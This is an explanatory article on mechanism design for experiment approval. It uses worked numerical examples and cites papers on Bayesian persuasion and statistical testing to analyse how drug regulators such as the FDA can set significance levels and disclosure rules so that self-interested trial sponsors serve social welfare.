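# Mechanism design for experiment approval: how a regulator can align experimenters with social welfare

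## Why do the experimenter and the regulator want different trials?

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to persuade a public agency that the drug works. The company designs, runs and pays for a clinical trial, and the agency uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug. Mechanism design for experiment approval is the study of the rules an agency can set about what evidence counts, how much is enough, who bears the cost and what the company must reveal. The aim is to find rules under which even a company that cares only about approval will run a trial that serves patients.

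The experimenter designs, pays for and runs the trial, and gains from approval. The regulator sets the rules and decides whether to approve. Much of the literature calls them the "agent" and the "principal". Drug approval is the standard case, but the same arrangement occurs outside medicine. The regulator can also be a journal reviewer or a technology manager, as in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024). The experimenter can also be a development economist who runs field trials to persuade policymakers, as in *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026).

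### Who designs, who pays, who decides

In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the procedure in the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, a company must test its drug and send the evidence to the agency's drug centre, which does not test drugs itself. Physicians, statisticians and other scientists at the centre review the evidence and approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks.

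The company also writes the trial plan. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the researcher or manufacturer decides who may take part, how many people, for how long, whether there is a control group, and how to analyse the data. Phase 3, the last and largest stage before approval, usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. The FDA says it and the company try to agree on the Phase 3 design after the mid-sized Phase 2, but developers do not have to take its suggestions, and it "allows wide latitude in clinical trial design". The FDA can stop a trial from starting, but rarely does. The grounds it lists are about protecting participants, and do not include that researchers would learn too little from the trial. They are unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators, misleading material for volunteers, and too little information about the trial's dangers.

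Tetenov (2013), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, based his analysis on three facts about people who propose innovations. They gain from approval even when the innovation does harm, they know things about its quality that the regulator does not, and they pay for the data before anyone knows the result. Much of the difficulty comes from the first two. A company that lost money on every useless drug it sold would have no reason to seek approval for one, and a company with no private knowledge could not mislead the regulator about a drug's quality.

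### A thousand products

Suppose 1,000 products come up for approval and 300 of them work. The other 700 are null products, meaning products no better than what patients already have. The regulator cannot tell which is which, so before any trial it gives each product a 30% chance of working. That starting belief is the prior. The belief it holds after seeing the trial is the posterior. (The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, uses both words in this sense.)

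Each product goes through one trial of a fixed size, and the regulator approves those that pass. The test's significance level, the highest probability that a null product passes, is 5%. Its power, the probability that a working product passes, is 80%.

| | Working products | Null products | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 240 | 35 | 275 |
| Rejected | 60 | 665 | 725 |
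| Welfare | +240 | −35 | 205 |

The bottom row is social welfare, the expected benefit to the people whom the decision affects. An approved working product scores +1, a rejected product scores 0, and an approved null product scores −1 because patients pay for it and risk side effects for no benefit. A regulator that could see which products work would reach 300. Without a trial, it would reject everything and get 0, because approving everything would score −400. With the trial, it gets 205, because a pass raises its estimate of the chance that a product works from 30% to about 87% (240 out of 275), and a fail lowers it to about 8% (60 out of 725).

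These numbers are simplified but plausible. Bates and colleagues use the same 5% and 80% in an illustration. The pass rate of 27.5% is within the 25–30% of drugs that move on from Phase 3 according to the FDA, although other mixtures of working and null products would give the same rate. The FDA's usual significance level is stricter, at 2.5% in the direction of benefit, with power of 80% or 90%.

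For a trial of this size and this mix of products, 5% is close to the best pass mark. On the usual normal approximation, the optimum is about 5.7%, which would add less than half a point of welfare. But if only 50 products in 1,000 worked, the same test would let through 40 good products and about 48 useless ones, and society would do better with no approvals at all.

The experimenter keeps a different score. Its private benefit is what it gains from approval whether or not the product works. If every approval is worth the same to the company that gets it, then the companies together count 240 + 35 = 275 successes where society counts 240 − 35. Write *B* for the private benefit, *c* for the cost of each participant and *n* for their number. The experimenter then wants to maximise

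*B* × Pr(approval) − *c* × *n*,

while the regulator wants to maximise the expected effect of whatever it approves. In Adusumilli and Vemulapati's model the fixed sum *B* is the only source of real conflict over the design. A company may also care how well its drug works, since good drugs sell better, and it may weigh wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections differently from the regulator. Neither changes the form of the trial it would choose. A payment that arrives on approval, however small the effect, does.

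### Entry, design and disclosure

The private benefit causes trouble at three points, and the remedies for each are different enough that it pays to keep them apart.

Entry is the decision to run a trial at all. Bates and colleagues consider a $10 million trial with a 5% significance level, where companies know whether their drugs work. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with a null (ineffective) drug expects $5 million in revenue from the trial and so loses $5 million on average. It stays out, and every approved drug works. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company expects $50 million in revenue and gains $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. With twenty null drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test's error rates are the same in both cases. In the running example, each extra null product that enters reduces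 welfare by 0.05, so another 4,100 of them would reduce it from 205 to zero.

A trial's design covers its size, how participants are split between the new treatment and the old, and the rule for when to stop. The experimenter's and regulator's interests partly overlap here. Older FDA guidance on trial statistics points out that a low chance of missing a working drug is in the company's own interest, and a company will pay for the participants needed to achieve it. Allocation also causes little conflict. In Adusumilli and Vemulapati's model, both sides want the same split because both want to learn the effect as cheaply as possible.

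The experimenter and the regulator disagree about how strong the evidence must be for a trial to count as a success. Suppose the same trial, with the same number of participants, uses a looser significance level of 20%. Power rises to 95%, and the regulator now approves 285 working products and 140 null ones. The companies get 425 approvals instead of 275, but welfare falls from 205 to 145. A product that passes this looser trial still has a 67% chance of working, so a regulator that sees only the finished result does better to approve it than to refuse. The regulator can object only by committing, before the trial starts, to a rule that it will stick to later.

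Trials that can stop early give the experimenter even more freedom. Adusumilli and Vemulapati note that, with no limits on the design, a company would end its trial as soon as the regulator became indifferent between approving and rejecting, when the estimated effect was barely above zero. Economists use the term Bayesian persuasion for this kind of choice about what a trial can reveal.

Once a company has its data, it chooses what to disclose. Suppose each company runs five of the 5% trials and submits only the best, and the regulator takes that trial at face value. A null product then has a 23% chance of at least one pass, so about 158 null products get through along with practically all 300 working ones, and welfare drops to about 142. Society is worse off than with one trial, even though five times as many patients took part. Drug law tries to prevent this by requiring marketing applications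 to the FDA to include all animal and human data. What companies report may also depend on the pass mark. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a company that decides whether to take part and what to report based on the regulator's pass mark, so the regulator has to consider both responses when setting it.

### Why not simply order the best trial?

A regulator with legal power over the market could in principle write the protocol itself. For instance, it could require a significance level of 1% and power of 99%, which would take about three and a half times as many participants. If every company still ran its trial, the regulator would approve 297 working products and 7 null ones, for a welfare of 290.

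But companies pay for the trials, and the extra cost would make some of them give up. If companies dropped three in ten of both the working and the null products, welfare would be 203, slightly less than with the ordinary trial. The best trial to require is therefore the most demanding one that companies with good products would still pay for. To find it, the regulator needs to know what trials cost those companies and what approval is worth to them.

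The regulator mostly does not know what a trial costs the experimenter. *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials* (2020) reports that companies routinely disclose little about the cost of the trials behind approvals, so it used estimates from an industry software tool, which can vary a hundredfold. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* says company figures are rarely available because they are confidential, and cites median estimates for a single trial from $19 million to $200 million.

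Adusumilli and Vemulapati point out that a regulator can't rely on companies to report their costs either, because a company can exaggerate them to win permission for a smaller trial. They add that regulators are often legally required to impose the same conditions on everyone, so even a regulator that learned one company's true costs might not be free to act on them. A uniform significance level doesn't require companies to reveal their costs, and Adusumilli and Vemulapati guess that these obstacles are why the 5% level is so widespread.

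### Rules that anticipate the response

Mechanism design is economists' general theory for problems like this. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award, which went to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, describes a mechanism as a game in which a rule, fixed beforehand, turns the participants' messages into an outcome. The designer predicts how self-interested participants with private information will act under each rule, then compares the outcomes. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a piano, no rule that leaves both free to walk away can secure every sale worth making, so the designer looks for the rule that loses the least. Similarly, a drug regulator should not expect to reach 300.

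In experiment approval, the regulator moves first by announcing its rule, and the experimenter then decides whether to enter, what trial to run and what to report. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes the regulator's task as designing the approval protocol and the test so that a developer pursuing its own interest also serves the regulator's interest.

Whether a stricter rule raises or lowers welfare can depend on how experimenters respond to it. Suppose that the owners of the 1,000 products know whether their products work, that a trial costs at least $10 million and that approval is worth $1 billion. At a 5% level, everyone enters and welfare is 205. Now suppose the regulator cuts the level to 0.5%, the stricter standard that Bates and colleagues consider. Owners of null products would expect to lose $5 million each, so they stay away. Power would fall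 to about 46% if the trials stayed the same, but owners of working products can restore it to 80% with nearly twice as many participants, for perhaps another $9 million. They do so because the recovered chance of approval is worth over $300 million to each of them. The regulator then approves 240 working products and no null ones, and welfare is 240. If the owners had not responded, only some 139 working products would have been approved and welfare would have fallen.

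In a small market, the same 0.5% rule reduces welfare to zero. If approval is worth only $20 million, a 5% level already keeps the null products out, and the owners of working products enter and produce the same 240. At 0.5%, nobody runs a trial because no trial size covers its costs. The original trial costs $10 million for an expected return of about $9.3 million, and the larger one costs about $19 million for an expected return of $16 million.

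## What trial would the experimenter choose if nothing limited the design?

Suppose the regulator doesn't commit to an approval rule in advance. It reads the result of a trial, estimates the chance that the product works, and approves if that does more good than harm on average. In the running example, a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, so the regulator approves at any chance of 50% or more. The experimenter knows this and can run any trial it likes, free of charge.

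Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) solved this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* for a prosecutor who chooses an investigation whose results a judge will see. Their numbers match the running example, since 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

The experimenter moves first and commits to a trial by announcing the possible results and how likely each one is for a working product and for a null one. The experimenter cannot change or hide the result afterwards. The regulator sees the result and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so its beliefs after the trial must average to its prior. In the ordinary 5% trial, the regulator's belief that a product works is 87% for the 27.5% of products that pass and 8% for the rest. These average to about 30%, the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction. For any set of beliefs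 that averages to the prior, some trial produces it.

So the experimenter can choose the regulator's beliefs directly, without working out the details of the trial. After a pass, the regulator should believe the product has exactly a 50% chance of working, since that is enough for approval and more confidence doesn't help the experimenter. After a fail, the belief should be 0%, since the regulator rejects either way and a lower belief after a fail lets more products pass. If a share *q* of products pass, then 0.5 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) must equal the prior of 0.3, so *q* is 0.6. The trial passes all 300 working products and 300 of the 700 null ones.

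| Trial | Working products approved | Null products approved | Chance of working after a pass | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Ordinary 5% trial | 240 | 35 | 87% | 205 |
| Perfect trial | 300 | 0 | 100% | 300 |
| Experimenter's best trial | 300 | 300 | 50% | 0 |

In the language of testing, the experimenter's best trial has 100% power and a 43% significance level. It never rejects a working product, which sounds like a virtue, but the regulator ends up no better off than with no trial at all. Nobody has fooled it. It knows the design, the motive behind it and the fact that half of what it approves is useless, and it approves because refusing would be no better. (If it rejected when indifferent, the experimenter would pass 299 null products instead of 300.)

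If the regulator could commit to approving only products that are at least 90% likely to work, the experimenter would choose a different trial, in which 300 working and 33 null products pass and welfare is 267. But as with the looser 20% test, the regulator would have to stick to its rule after seeing the results.

### The picture behind the calculation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method is easiest to see on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the regulator's belief, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the experimenter's payoff, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The payoff stays at 0 up to a belief of 0.5, then jumps to 1.

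A pass-or-fail trial gives two points on this step, one for each result. The experimenter's chance of approval is the height of the line between them at a belief of 0.3. For the ordinary trial, the line runs from (0.08, 0) to (0.87, 1) and the height is 0.275. For a perfect trial, it runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the height is 0.3. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), with a height of 0.6. No line can do better, because the left end can't go below a belief of 0 and the right end can't reach a payoff of 1 at a belief below 0.5.

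Doing this for every prior gives the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never dips below the payoff and never bends upwards. Here it rises in a straight line to (0.5, 1) and then stays flat. The experimenter gains from a trial wherever the envelope lies above the payoff. At a prior above 0.5 the two coincide, so the experimenter prefers to run no trial, because the regulator would already approve and a result could only hurt the chance of approval. If a company's earnings instead rose faster and faster with the regulator's confidence, the payoff would curve upwards everywhere and the company would choose a perfect trial.

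### Can a real trial come close?

No company can order a trial that passes exactly three in seven null products, but the ordinary trial can get surprisingly close. Suppose its size stays the same, but the company reports only "pass" or "fail", with the significance level set at about 42%. Then about 297 working products and 297 null ones pass, and the regulator, seeing only "pass", is just willing to approve all 593 or so.

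This depends on hiding the detailed data from the regulator. A regulator that saw the full data would pick out the weak passes and reject them, and welfare would return to about 205. In *Experimental Persuasion*, Ball and Espin-Sanchez (2021) study an experimenter who chooses from a limited set of feasible experiments, both when it can commit to blurring the outcome and when it cannot. The FDA requires companies to submit their data, so a drug company mostly cannot blur the outcome and has to persuade through the size of the trial and when it ends.

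### What changes when information costs money?

*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) adds a cost of investigation to the same example. The cost is proportional to how much the investigation reduces uncertainty on average, measured by entropy, which is highest at 50–50 and zero at certainty. The graphical method still works, with the cost subtracted from the payoff at each belief.

With a cost parameter of 2, the best investigation leads to conviction 43% of the time instead of 60%. The believed probability of guilt is still 50% after a good result, but it is 15% instead of zero after a bad one, because proving innocence conclusively now costs too much. Of the thousand products, the regulator approves about 216 working and 216 null ones and rejects 84 working ones. At a cost parameter of 10, the experimenter runs no trial.

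Welfare is zero in all three cases. Costs reduce the experimenter's payoff and the amount anyone learns, but they don't reduce welfare, because the regulator never receives evidence strong enough to make approval clearly worthwhile. This result is specific to examples like this one. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which higher costs leave the decision-maker better off. When the two sides want the same thing, higher costs hurt both.

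### An experimenter that controls only the number of participants

*Persuasion Through Trial Design* (Arcuri, 2021) studies a researcher who chooses only how many people to enrol. Each participant improves with probability *ρ* if the treatment works and 1 − *ρ* if it does not, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. The policymaker adopts the treatment if this difference is large enough. Participants cost nothing. Under preregistration the researcher fixes the number of participants in advance, and under sequential sampling she sees each outcome before deciding whether to enrol another person.

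In one of Arcuri's examples, the prior is 30%, the threshold is 50% and *ρ* = 0.68, so the policymaker needs two more successes than failures to approve a product. A sequential researcher keeps enrolling until she is two successes ahead. Every working product gets there eventually, and a null product does so with probability (0.32/0.68)², or 22%. That makes 455 approvals per thousand products and welfare of 145. If she must fix the size in advance, she cannot stop as soon as she is two ahead, and her best choice is a trial of about 60 people, which passes 299 working products and one null.

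The same calculation for other values of *ρ* shows when the ranking flips:

| Chance that a participant's outcome points the right way | Sequential: approvals | Sequential: welfare | Preregistered: approvals | Preregistered: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 557 | 43 | about 300 | about 300 |
| 68% | 455 | 145 | 300 | 298 |
| 75% | 533 | 67 | 400 | 50 |

As each participant becomes less informative, the sequential researcher gets closer to the full 600 approvals, because she can stop almost exactly at the threshold, and the preregistered trial gets closer to a perfect one. When participants are very informative, a preregistered trial reveals less than a sequential one. At 75%, a single success is enough to persuade, so the preregistered researcher enrols only one person, while a sequential researcher whose first participant fails continues and reveals more. The upper rows are closer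 to drug approval, where phase 3 trials need hundreds of patients because one patient's outcome is weak evidence.

The preregistered trial is near-perfect largely because participants are free, though. At *ρ* = 0.68, a trial of ten people already yields 289 approvals per thousand products, with welfare of 199. Going from ten to 60 people adds about 11 approvals per thousand, so a company would do it only if an approval were worth more than the cost of about 4,400 participants.

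### Stopping whenever the estimate turns positive

In Adusumilli and Vemulapati's model, a product's effect can take any value, and the experimenter pays for each participant. The regulator approves the product if its estimate of the effect, which combines the data with the prior, is zero or higher. With no limit on the design, the stopping boundary for approval (the estimate at which the experimenter ends the trial and wins approval) is zero throughout the trial.

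The rejection boundary, by contrast, lies strictly below zero. A company with a mildly negative estimate keeps enrolling participants because the estimate may still turn positive, and it stops only when that chance no longer justifies the cost of enrolling more. The larger the private benefit, the longer it continues.

Each approved product then has an expected effect of about zero, which is the continuous version of 300 working products alongside 300 null ones. If the prior estimate is zero, which Adusumilli and Vemulapati consider reasonable for clinical trials, the company would stop before enrolling anyone. It makes no difference whether the regulator approves or rejects at exactly zero, because an estimate that moves continuously and touches zero will cross it almost immediately. Their proposed welfare minimum raises the approval boundary above zero early in the trial.

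### Commitment, honest reporting and a shared prior

Kamenica and Gentzkow thought their commitment assumption suited medical research, because companies have to register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. They also showed that the company doesn't need to commit to reporting every result. If the regulator knows the design and the company can withhold a result but not forge one, the outcome is the same as with full reporting.

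*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs one public experiment, may then run others in private, and shows only the results it likes. When the decision is a plain yes or no, the experimenter can still get its 600 approvals. Secret trials would gain it nothing, because the products that passed are already approved and the ones that failed are certainly null.

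An intermediate decision changes that. In Dai and colleagues' example, the sender gets 0 if the chance of a good state is below one third, 2 if it is between one third and two thirds, and 3 above that. If the chance is one half, the sender could privately run a conclusive experiment and reveal it only if the result was good. The receiver anticipates this and treats silence as a bad sign. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many private experiments the sender can run, the sender can't reach its full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium. If the receiver knows the number exactly, the problem disappears, because the sender can run that many uninformative experiments and show them all.

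If trials are costly, a company whose product fails probably has a reason to secretly run another trial, even when approval is yes-or-no. With Gentzkow and Kamenica's cost parameter of 2, a product that fails still has a 15% chance of working.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) removes the public experiment as well. The sender privately runs as many experiments as chance allows and discloses whichever results it wants. It can still do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has an available response that is bad enough for the sender. In the paper's example, the receiver must be 75% sure that a product is good. If the sender can run two experiments on average, the single pass it discloses must imply an 83% chance at face value, which the receiver discounts to 75%. This result is weaker than it looks beside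 Dai and colleagues' because it relies on a looser notion of equilibrium, which restricts the receiver's beliefs less after an unexpected disclosure. Both models also assume that the receiver knows how likely hidden experiments are and discounts for them correctly.

A regulator might not know the design either. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) studies a decision-maker who learns what messages mean from a sample of past cases. As the sample grows, the outcome converges to the standard one, where the decision-maker knows the design. When the sample is small, the sender may choose a more informative experiment than it otherwise would. For many problems, a finite sample is best for the decision-maker, because the sender adapts to the sample size and more data can leave the decision-maker worse off.

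The company's choice of trial depends on the regulator's prior, not its own. Suppose the company thinks its product has a 50% chance of working and the regulator thinks 30%. The company still wants the trial that passes every working product and as many null ones as the regulator will tolerate, and that number depends on the regulator's prior. If the regulator believed 10% when the truth was 30%, the company could pass only one null product in nine and welfare would be 222, so the regulator's scepticism would have the same effect as a stricter threshold.

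Adusumilli and Vemulapati defend assuming a common prior, arguing that the company and the regulator can estimate it from Phase 2 results or earlier trials, and that companies must disclose what they know before Phase 3. They concede that past trials are a better guide for follow-up drugs than for the first drug of a new kind. If a company does withhold private evidence, its choice of trial can reveal what it knows. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) extends the persuasion model to senders with private evidence.

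### Designing against a fixed test

Most regulators apply a test they fixed beforehand, rather than approving at whatever belief makes them indifferent between approving and rejecting. The experimenter then designs the trial around that test. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) develops a general method for this, which trains a design policy on simulated trials using whatever rule the decision-maker will apply.

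The method was tried on a simulated two-stage trial of a therapy that might help everyone or only patients with a certain biomarker. After the first stage, the company can stop, continue with the biomarker group, or continue with everyone, and the regulator then applies a fixed test. The learned design was worth €57.8 million to the company on average, against €52.3 million for the best one-stage trial. A design made for a regulator that acted on the company's beliefs and aims ran no trial, so it was worth nothing under the fixed test.

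In a second simulation, a manufacturer inspects a lot of goods to convince a sceptical buyer, who suspects four of the lot's 16 zones. The learned policy made 96% of its first five inspections in those zones. A policy that ignored the buyer's beliefs made 15% there and stopped once the manufacturer itself was sure, and the buyer accepted fewer than 1% of the lots.

Iqbal and Rainforth also proved that, for rules based on the posterior, better data is guaranteed not to hurt the experimenter only if its expected loss is a concave function of the posterior. An experimenter that only wants approval from a regulator with a 50% threshold fails this condition, which is why it gets 600 approvals from a blurred trial but 300 from a perfect one.

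A fixed significance level removes most of that freedom. In Hossain and colleagues' model, a company whose product is worse than the existing treatment runs the smallest trial allowed, since every extra participant makes a pass less likely. Companies with better products add participants as long as the higher chance of approval is worth the cost. Loosening the level can make a product less likely to pass, because the company may respond by shrinking its trial too much. If all thousand products enter and the level stays at 5%, about 35 null products are approved however the companies design their trials. If every working product also passed, the companies would get 335 approvals instead of 600, and welfare would be 265 instead of zero.

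## Can the significance level keep out products that do not work?

A 5% significance level doesn't limit how many products that don't work companies bring to trial. If they bring 10,000, the regulator approves about 500. Tetenov proposes choosing the level based on the company's finances, so that testing a product that doesn't work loses money on average and companies don't run the trial.

### The level as a deterrent

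Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, sets up a one-off game. The regulator commits to a test. A company that knows how good its product is then decides whether to pay *C* for a trial. If the product passes, the company collects a prize *R*, the private benefit of approval in money. If it fails, *C* is gone. A trial therefore pays when

Pr(pass) × *R* > *C*, or Pr(pass) > *C*/*R*.

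A null product passes with a probability no higher than the significance level. If the level is at most *C*/*R*, the cost of the trial divided by the prize for approval, a trial of a null product can't be expected to make money. For a $10 million trial and a $100 million prize, that level is 10%. Working products pass more often than null ones, so at a level of exactly *C*/*R*, a trial of any working product is still profitable on average. Oddly, if the test succeeds in making null products a bad bet, nobody submits one and there are none for it to detect.

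Tetenov shows that setting the significance level at *C*/*R* is minimax, meaning that its worst case is at least as good as any other rule's. At any level above *C*/*R*, welfare is negative in the worst case, where every product is bad and all of them enter. At or below *C*/*R*, no bad products enter, so welfare can't fall below zero. Refusing everything also guarantees this, but it rejects the good products too. Since *C*/*R* is the highest level that keeps bad products out, it approves good products more often than any stricter level, with no loss elsewhere.

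This result depends on companies choosing whether to enter trials. If products entered trials regardless of the test, the only way to guarantee no loss would be to approve nothing. Statisticians have found the 5% convention hard to justify in that setting. A regulator who minimises the worst-case regret, the gap between what a rule achieves and what the best decision would have achieved, approves whenever the estimated effect is positive, which is a 50% significance level. Tetenov notes that the regulator would have to weigh losses 102 times as heavily as gains to arrive at 5% this way.

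The weight a regulator should give the worst case depends on the supply of bad ideas. Tetenov argues that this supply is practically unlimited, because anyone can propose a treatment that is worse than the existing one, and if testing such treatments were profitable, everyone could do it. A regulator with a less pessimistic prior should set a looser level than *C*/*R*, accepting some slightly harmful products in exchange for a higher chance of approving every good one. As the regulator becomes surer that nearly all proposals are bad, its best level converges to *C*/*R*. It can't easily check that belief, though, because it never sees the proposals that its existing rule deters.

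### What a placebo is worth

The deterrent rule also gives the prize at which a company with a null product breaks even on average, which is the trial cost divided by the significance level. In Bates and colleagues' example of a $10 million trial at a 5% level, the break-even prize is $200 million, so companies with null products stay out when the prize is $100 million and enter when it is $1 billion.

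Bates and colleagues apply the same calculation to the FDA, estimating what a company could expect to earn from a placebo. They assume that final-stage trials cost $50 million in total and compare three simplified versions of the agency's evidence standard.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Prize of $1 billion | Prize of $10 billion | Prize of $100 billion | Break-even prize |
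|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| Two trials, either one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | about $1 billion |

A company breaks even on testing a drug that does not work when the payoff from approval equals the $50 million cost divided by the drug's chance of passing. With two trials, that chance is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0625%, so the payoff would have to be $80 billion, which only a handful of the best-selling drugs in history have reached. The third protocol is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one failure.

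The $80 billion figure assumes that a company gets only two attempts. Suppose instead that the FDA counted any two successes and ignored failures, and that each trial cost $25 million. A null product succeeds once in 40 attempts on average, so two successes would take an average of 80 trials and cost $2 billion. The break-even prize would fall from $80 billion to $2 billion. A rule that requires only one success doesn't have this weakness because, as Tetenov points out, if a single attempt loses money on average, so do repeated attempts. The two-trial rule is protected because the FDA sees the failures and counts them against the drug.

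### How many trials does the FDA ask for now?

In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner and the head of its biologics centre announced that one main trial, plus confirmatory evidence, would be the new default. Prasad and Makary (2026) write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that dropping the second trial raises false positives for inert substances from 6 in 10,000 to 250 in 10,000, and that a single trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

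With one trial at the 2.5% level, the break-even prize is 40 times the trial's cost, or $2 billion for a $50 million trial. A company testing a placebo with a $10 billion prize expected to lose $44 million under the two-trial rule, but now expects to gain $200 million. If the $50 million covered both trials, a single trial costs $25 million and the break-even prize is $1 billion. That is one-eightieth of the break-even prize under the two-trial rule, because dropping the second trial makes a false approval 40 times as likely and halves what the company spends. With Prasad and Makary's own trial costs, the break-even prize is between $1.2 billion and $6 billion.

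The FDA's actual standard is stricter than the one in this calculation. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance the agency issued in June, sets out the details. The agency generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as successful trials of the same drug in a related disease. The 2.5% level remains common, but the agency may ask for a stricter one if prior evidence for the drug is weak, and may accept a looser one in some circumstances. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that companies ask for examples of when a stricter or looser level would apply, and notes that comments were due by 22 September.

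Past practice was also tougher. According to research that Bates and colleagues cite, every drug that the FDA approved on a single main trial from 2012 to 2016, outside cancer and rare diseases, had a p-value below 0.005. If the FDA keeps to that standard, the break-even prize for a $50 million trial is $10 billion rather than $2 billion. Requiring confirmatory evidence also helps, mostly by limiting which null products can enter, because a company often has or lacks that evidence before the trial starts. The requirement does little to change the odds for null products that do enter.

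The change may also be smaller than it looks. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued the studies behind all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies per approval was one from 2017 onward.

Prasad and Makary mainly argue that two trials made sense when developers tested inert substances, whereas modern developers know a drug's mechanism and can measure its effect on the body along the way. That may be true of the drugs developers test now, but they chose those drugs under the old rule, and whether a drug is worth testing depends on what the test costs and how easy it is to pass. The two officials expect the new rule to cause a surge in drug development. In Tetenov's model, some of the additional products would be ones that weren't worth testing before.

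The FDA's draft guidance has the same gap. The FDA correctly says there that the right level depends on the prior probability that a drug works. But if a looser level attracts worse candidates, that probability falls after the regulator has used it to choose the level.

### When companies also choose the size of the trial

The company in Tetenov's model decides only whether to run a trial. Hossain and colleagues also let it choose the number of participants, at a fixed cost plus a cost for each one. The regulator in their model wants to avoid approving products that are worse than the existing treatment and to avoid missing better ones, including those whose owners never run a trial.

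Each significance level sets a cut-off in effectiveness, and only companies with products above it enter. Loosening the level lowers the cut-off. The critical threshold is the significance level at which the cut-off equals the effectiveness of the existing treatment.

A product exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the significance level, however large the trial is. Its owner therefore runs the smallest trial allowed and breaks even when the significance level times *R* equals the cost of that trial. So the critical threshold is Tetenov's *C*/*R*, with *C* now the cost of the smallest permitted trial.

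When the significance level is below the critical threshold, no bad products enter, so there are no false approvals and raising the level only reduces the number of good products missed. Above the threshold, raising the level increases false approvals and reduces misses. The regulator's best level is therefore never below the threshold, whatever it believes about the mix of products and however it weighs the two errors. If it considers false approvals much worse than misses, its best level may be close to the threshold.

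Hossain and colleagues prove that, in their model, a looser significance level never makes a good product less likely to pass, even if companies respond by running smaller trials. The looser level makes extra power cheaper, so the company saves money and still buys at least as much power. For example, suppose that a trial with a 5% level and 80% power costs $10 million, that costs are proportional to the number of participants, and that the prize is $100 million. At a 5% level, the company's best trial costs about $17 million and has 95% power. At a 20% level, the best trial costs about $11 million and has 96% power.

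A regulator that looks only at the trials it receives could still wrongly conclude that loosening the significance level makes it miss more good products. When the level loosens, companies whose products are only slightly better than the existing treatment start running trials, and those products often fail. In one of Hossain and colleagues' simulations, where most good products are only slightly better, the failure rate among good products in trials rises as the level loosens. But the total number of good products that go unapproved falls, because companies previously didn't run trials of the marginal ones at all.

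Hossain and colleagues test the model on rough public figures for three categories of drug. The last column of the table gives the results of the formula above when the smallest trial has 300 participants.

| Category | Median fixed cost | Cost per participant | Revenue if approved | Revenue at which 5% is the critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $648 million | about $130,000 | $1.5–50 billion | $14 billion |
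| Cardiovascular | $141 million | about $130,000 | $1–10 billion (median $3.6 billion) | $3.6 billion |
| Vaccines | $886 million | $50,000 | $6.9–36.9 billion | $18 billion |

They conclude that a 5% significance level is about right for a drug with median revenue in each category. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so the conventional level keeps out good drugs with modest sales without preventing any false approvals.

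These numbers are weaker evidence than the match suggests. The fixed costs include research and development as well as trials, and a company deciding whether to run a final trial has already spent much of that money. Only the money it has yet to spend can deter it. If that is $50 million and approval would bring in $14 billion in revenue, the critical threshold is 0.4%, not 5%. Using profit instead of revenue would raise the threshold, but profit would have to be a very small share of revenue to bring it back to 5%.

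### Companies that are unsure of their own products

Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works. A company that thinks its product is probably null is harder to deter than one that knows it is. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its product is null, the trial has 80% power, and the significance level is 10%, which is *C*/*R* for a $10 million trial and a $100 million prize. The product passes with a probability of 10.7%, so the expected prize is $10.7 million, more than the trial costs. For every thousand products like this one, the regulator approves on average 99 null ones and eight that work.

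Tetenov shows that, under some conditions on the data and the prize, a level of *C*/*R* still keeps out every uncertain company whose product would do harm on average, judged by the company's own beliefs. But in that model the harm from a product shrinks to zero as its effect approaches zero. The guarantee fails if a useless product leaves patients worse off, as it does in the running example.

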